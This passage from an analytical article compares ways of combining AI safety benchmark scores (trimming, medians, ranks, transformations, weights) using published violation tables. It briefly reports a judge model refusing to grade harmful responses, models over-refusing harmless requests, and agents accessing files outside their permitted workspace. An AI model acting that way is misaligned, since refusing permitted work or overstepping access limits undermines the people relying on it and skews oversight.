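| Median | 2% | 4% | 8% |

A looks better the more scores these rules discard, and it is the safest model by the median. Its 30% rate on weapons could be anything from 9% to 100% without changing its median or either of its trimmed means. A concave transformation also reduces the influence of such a score, but the average still rises when the score does.

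Trimming also means the evaluator compares the models on different tasks. Dropping each model's highest and lowest scores removes A's bad result on weapons but keeps the good result of B, whose highest rate is for privacy.

Using the interquartile mean could even improve the safety grade of a system that performs badly only on weapons. In an earlier example, a system had a violation rate of 13% for weapons and 1% for each of eleven other hazards, while the reference system had 2% for every hazard. Their pooled rates are equal, so the system gets a Good under MLCommons' rules. The interquartile mean ignores the three worst hazards out of twelve, so it is 1% for the system and 2% for the reference. The ratio is 0.5, which raises the grade to Very Good.

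On HELM Safety, trimming would remove much of the information that separates the models. Grok-4's HarmBench score is by far the lowest of its five. Leaving out each model's highest and lowest scores would reduce the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4 from 0.14 to at most 0.07. Kaiyom and colleagues describe HarmBench as the most difficult of the five benchmarks, which makes it a poor candidate for removal.

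After trimming, the choice of λ can still change which model looks safer. With the highest and lowest scores removed, B looks safer than A on the original scale (3.7% against 4.0%), but A looks safer at λ = 0 (2.9% against 3.5%). The median of an odd number of tasks avoids this, because an increasing transformation applied to every score leaves the same score in the middle. Unlike ranks, though, the median requires scores that are comparable between tasks, since it treats a 4% rate for fraud as worse than a 2% rate for weapons.

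The best reason to trim is that an extreme score may be a measurement error, but even then discarding it can be risky. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, it failed to grade 27% of one model's HarmBench responses, often because it refused to grade harmful text. They found that these failures occurred where the responses were more harmful, so leaving those responses out would have made the model look safer. Repeating the test or checking the responses by hand would show whether an extreme score is real.

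An evaluator who worries about dangerous extremes can instead discard only the good results. The average result on the two worst tasks is then 19.5% for A, 5.5% for B and 10.5% for C.

### When to use ranks

Ranks are most useful when the scores are ordinal. For example, a majority contest between a company graded A and F and one graded C and C− ends in a tie, and nobody has to decide how many points each letter is worth.

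Ranks also suit measures whose units can't be compared, such as a violation rate, a judge's rating and the number of hours testers needed to get past a model's safeguards. Putting these on a common scale would require a conversion that may be hard to defend.

If people can't agree on how important the tasks are, using ranks prevents a task from dominating just because its scores vary more. But giving every task one vote is still a choice of weights, and a subject with several near-duplicate tasks still counts extra. When there are only two models, an evaluator who accepts equal votes and uses only the order has little choice but majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only method that treats all voters (here, tasks) and both candidates (here, models) alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

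If the evaluator knows the severities, ranks discard the information that matters most. Ranks also work poorly with only two models and a few tasks, because each result counts equally whatever its size. They work poorly, too, when most of the differences between models are within the margin of error. Perlitz and colleagues found that neighbouring models on HELM often switched places by chance even with all the test questions, whereas a quarter of the questions kept the error rate below 5% for models two places apart. When most differences are within the margin of error, broad tiers would be more reliable than exact ranks.

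Ranks also can't show whether a model is safe enough to release. Kaiyom and colleagues warn that even the best-performing models on HELM Safety are very likely to behave unsafely in some cases. If every model's violation rate doubled on every task, the ranks would stay the same, so a limit on the weapons rate would have to use the rate itself. A model's win rate can also fall when better models join the comparison, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

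Some benchmarks report both kinds of result. *fev-bench* publishes an average of relative errors alongside its win rate because the win rate ignores the size of the differences and changes as new models are added. For the three models here, a buyer would learn more from seeing A's win rate of 60% next to its weapons rate of 30% than from either number alone.

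## How much the choice changes real rankings

No published study appears to have ranked AI models by safety with and without the modulus transformation. The closest evidence is *SPQR* (2025), which combines several scores to rank eleven methods for making image generators safer. It then varies the normalisation, the weights and a parameter called the robustness temperature. The top three methods stayed the same in all nine variants, and Spearman's rank correlation with the original order (1 means identical) never fell below 0.964. The last two methods swapped places when the normalisation changed. Swapping two neighbours among eleven gives a correlation of 0.991, so the variants with lower correlations must have changed the order more.

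### Twenty language models, five rules

Testing different rules for combining scores on language models requires a violation rate for every model on every task. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists only grades, but Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, publish the rates of 24 models in nine categories of harm. They generated the prompts with a language model, based partly on reports of real AI incidents.

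The table shows 20 of the 24 models, under the names that Deniz and colleagues use. It omits the four Gemma-3 models because their percentages imply different numbers of prompts per category. Each cell is the percentage of responses judged unsafe, and the last column is the plain mean of the nine categories. This mean and the rankings below are new calculations from the published rates.

| Model | Cyber | Violence | Sexual | Illegal | Privacy | Deception | Toxicity | Ethics | Hate | Mean |
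|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-120B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude-3.5 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
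| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-20B | 6.6 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 15.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude-4.5 | 13.2 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Phi-4 | 24.5 | 17.8 | 13.6 | 21.1 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 11.7 |
| Gemma4-26B | 17.2 | 18.8 | 34.0 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 11.9 | 26.4 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 19.2 |
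| Gemma4-31B | 21.2 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 13.0 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 10.0 | 20.4 |
| Grok 3 | 50.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 11.3 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.6 | 31.3 | 23.3 | 41.2 | 29.3 | 21.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 41.1 | 38.2 | 29.1 | 42.1 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 20.8 | 19.7 | 13.6 | 29.6 |
| Grok 4 | 46.4 | 34.2 | 40.8 | 22.8 | 29.3 | 28.1 | 30.6 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
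| Grok 4.1 | 45.0 | 31.9 | 46.6 | 15.8 | 24.4 | 34.0 | 34.7 | 21.2 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 59.6 | 47.0 | 42.7 | 53.1 | 49.2 | 37.5 | 47.2 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 49.1 | 29.2 | 24.2 | 28.5 | 44.8 |

With rates in percent, the modulus means at λ = 0.5 and λ = 0 rank all 20 models identically, and almost exactly as the plain mean does. The next table gives the positions of eight models, with 1 as the safest. The other twelve keep their places under the modulus mean and mean rank, and ranking by worst category moves them by at most two places.

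| Model | Plain mean | Modulus mean (λ = 0.5 or 0) | Mean rank | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 (tied) |
| GPT-20B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Grok 3 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The modulus transformation reverses the order of only two of the 190 pairs among the twenty models. Both pairs are closely related models that the test can't separate. Grok 4 leads Grok 4.1 by 0.3 percentage points in the plain mean, with a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference. The two Qwen models differ by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.5.

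The order is stable because most of these models are far apart. In 155 of the 190 pairs, one model's sorted rates are nowhere above the other's, so no increasing transformation could reverse their order. When choosing prompts for the benchmark, Deniz and colleagues gave the most weight to those on which models disagree, which spreads the models out. A benchmark on which most models score about the same would probably produce more reversals.

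Ranking by the worst category has a much larger effect, with 18 reversals and two ties. DeepSeek-R1 falls from 15th to last because it gives unsafe responses to 66% of the cyber prompts. At λ = 0 it stays 15th, with a modulus mean of 24.8%.

### Two Stanford benchmarks

The same calculation gives a similar result on two smaller tables. The first is the HELM Safety table shown at the beginning, with six models and five tests. The second, from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), lists eight models' AIR-Bench scores in four broad categories. Kaiyom and colleagues describe AIR-Bench as based on the risk categories in developers' policies and in regulations. Higher scores are safer on both benchmarks, so the calculation uses the distance from a perfect score, in percentage points. For example, a score of 0.65 becomes 35.

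| Reversals compared with the plain mean | *SSP-Bench* (190 pairs) | AIR-Bench (28 pairs) | HELM Safety (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus mean, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Modulus mean, λ = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean rank | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst task | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The single reversal by mean rank on AIR-Bench changes the winner:

| Distance from a perfect score | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
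| System and operational risks | 2 | 19 |
| Content safety risks | 17 | 12 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 3 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 5 | 5 |
| **Plain mean** | **7.3** | **9.8** |
| **Modulus mean, λ = 0** | **5.6** | **7.9** |
| **Mean rank among eight models** | **1.6** | **1.4** |

GPT-5 leads by 17 points in one category, while Claude leads by five points in another and two in a third. Ranks don't reflect the size of those leads, so Claude comes first when they are used. The modulus transformation preserves enough of the 17-point gap to keep GPT-5 ahead.

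### A reversal between close competitors

The modulus transformation can still change which of two leading models looks safer. *AcademiClaw* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks and scores their safety in five categories, with 100 as a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same plain mean. The table shows how many points each model falls short of 100.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
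|---|---|---|
| First category | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Second category | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Third category (boundary compliance) | 15.4 | 29.0 |
| Fourth category | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Fifth category | 24.9 | 18.1 |
| **Plain mean** | **13.1** | **13.2** |
| **Modulus mean, λ = 0.5** | **12.2** | **11.6** |
| **Modulus mean, λ = 0** | **11.4** | **10.0** |

Claude leads by 0.1 points in the plain mean, but GPT-5.4 leads by 1.4 points at λ = 0. The transformation helps GPT-5.4 because its shortfall is concentrated in boundary compliance, which measures whether an agent stays within the files and folders it has permission to use. At λ = 0, losing one more point there lowers GPT-5.4's overall score about a tenth as much as losing one more point in the fourth category.

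Whether that is reasonable depends on how bad these violations are. *AcademiClaw* recorded 217 high-severity violations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 31.6 for boundary compliance. Most of the violations involved files outside the agent's workspace. An assessor who worries about agents reading or changing the wrong files would want this category to count for more, not less. The benchmark's published overall scores, which aren't plain means of the five categories, put Claude ahead by 88.7 to 87.5.

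### Logits, geometric means and capability tests

Studies of capability benchmarks have used other transformations, and they show that the best one depends on what the scores are for. Many use the *logit*, log(p/(1 − p)). For violation rates above 50%, the logit makes the worst scores more extreme, which is the opposite of what the modulus transformation does.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) applies the logit to scores on 820 reasoning problems. It fits an *item response* model, which estimates each AI model's ability while allowing for how difficult and how informative each problem is. The data cover 53 configurations, most of which pair a model with a setting for how long it reasons. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so the paper first replaces each score p with 0.998p + 0.001.

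This small correction plays the same role as the added 1 in the modulus transformation. It gives a score of zero a logit of −6.9, while a score of one half has a logit of 0. Making the correction ten times smaller would lower the logit for a score of zero to −9.2, so a complete failure would count a third more.

Patel and colleagues say that their method produces the same ranking as the raw mean. The one change they highlight came from how failed attempts were scored, not from their method. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had a lower raw mean than at the next setting down because 2.3% of its attempts failed for technical reasons and counted as zeros. Treating those attempts as missing put the highest setting back in front.

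In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. They tried seven transformations with each of twelve prediction methods. The best combination that could predict every score used logits, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. When two models' true scores were at least five points apart, its predictions put them in the right order 92.1% of the time.

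Averaging logits did badly in a different test. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) asked models whether content was safe using 15 different wordings of the question, then compared 13 methods of combining the 15 probabilities into one. It tested them on 14 model-benchmark pairs, using a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The plain mean of the probabilities was best on 12 of the 14 pairs. Averaging the logits was best on one and had an average rank of 9.8 out of 13.

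Both studies had correct answers for choosing between transformations, the hidden scores in one and the safety labels in the other. There is no correct safety average to compare with, and predicting a violation rate well doesn't determine how much that rate should count.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, studied harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and manages its work. They ran 52,168 attempts at tasks from six benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they divided each harness's result by the best harness's result, then took the plain mean of these ratios across benchmarks. They combined each harness's averages across models with a geometric mean, to penalise a harness that works badly with any one model.

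Suppose one harness reaches 95, 95 and 50% of the best results with three models, and another reaches 78% with all three. The first has the higher plain mean, 80% to 78%, but the lower geometric mean, 76.7% to 78%. The choice of mean hardly matters when the values are less uneven. For 90, 80 and 70%, the plain mean is 80% and the geometric mean is 79.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenCode consistently ranked first, but that the middle ranks depended on which models and benchmarks they included.

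### Weights and the choice of tasks

Evaluators can also change a ranking by changing how much each task counts, without transforming any scores. In a plain mean, splitting a benchmark into two halves and reporting them separately doubles its weight relative to every other benchmark.

Doubling the weight of one category in the *SSP-Bench* table reverses between zero and five of the 190 model pairs, and toxicity has the largest effect. Weighting categories by their number of prompts, which ranges from 66 to 304 according to the published percentages, reverses four pairs. These effects are about as small as that of the modulus transformation, also because most of the models are far apart. But much larger changes in weight are possible if the categories differ in severity. Ranking the models by toxicity alone would reverse 30 pairs.

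Changing the category weights can also reverse the order of two models when the usual transformations can't. GPT-5 has a lower modulus mean than Claude-4.5 at every λ of 1 or less. But Claude-4.5 ranks ahead if toxicity counts three times as much as each of the other categories, because its unsafe rate on toxicity is 6% and GPT-5's is 15%. A benchmark designer could cause this reversal by replacing one toxicity test with three similar ones.

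Adding or removing tasks that measure something different can change rankings even more. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that the choice of benchmark tasks can decide which machine-learning method looks best. In a recent example from safety testing, Deniz and colleagues compared their new ranking with one from an existing set of nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measure whether its output contains harmful language.

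The comparison used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With all nine tests, tau was −0.016, so the rankings agreed on about 49% of pairs, no better than chance. With only the seven refusal tests, tau was 0.670, so they agreed on about 84% of pairs.

Removing the two tests must have changed the order of at least a third of all pairs for agreement to rise that much. The modulus transformation changed the order of 1% of pairs in the *SSP-Bench* table. The two figures come from different sets of tests, and scores on the older tests were close to the maximum, which makes their rankings easier to change. Even so, evaluators should probably spend more time choosing tasks than choosing λ.

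### More than one kind of safety

Removing two tests matters so much because safety tests don't all measure the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

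If three factors matter, a single average trades them off against each other, weighting each by the number of benchmarks that measure it. Suppose a hypothetical set of eight benchmarks has five for refusal, two for truthfulness and one for contextual harm. A plain mean then gives refusal 62.5% of the weight, whether or not anyone thinks it is that important.

Suppose Model X fails 6% of the time on the refusal benchmarks and 24% on the other three, while Model Y fails 15% of the time on each of the eight. The table shows the result if the evaluator uses one benchmark per factor instead.

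| Benchmarks | Plain mean, X | Modulus mean at λ = 0, X | Either mean, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five refusal, two truthfulness, one contextual | 12.8% | 10.3% | 15% |
| One for each factor | 18.0% | 15.4% | 15% |

X ranks as safer with the first set of benchmarks and Y with the second, and the transformation doesn't change either result. It can reduce the influence of a high rate, but it doesn't account for which benchmarks measure the same factor.

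Deniz and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. No increasing transformation of the violation rate can account for these unnecessary refusals, so the evaluator has to measure them with a separate test.

Published averages often mix such factors. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* is a plain average of six tests, where lower is safer. One test measures how much a model helps with biology questions whose answers could also be used to do harm, and another measures overconfidence on difficult academic questions. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first when the newsletter appeared, with an average of 33.6. A well-calibrated model that helps with dangerous biology could have the same average as an overconfident model that refuses to help.

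*DeepSight* (2026) shows how much the leader can depend on the type of risk. It tested 14 models for nine severe risks. Eight models came first on at least one risk, and none came first on more than two. In the overall ranking, Kimi-K2-Thinking led with an average safety rate of 74.9%, followed by GPT-4o with 73.6% and GPT-5.2 with 73.1%. These gaps are small enough that changing the weights or the transformation could plausibly reorder the top three. Someone worried about one risk would learn more from the scores for that risk than from the overall ranking.
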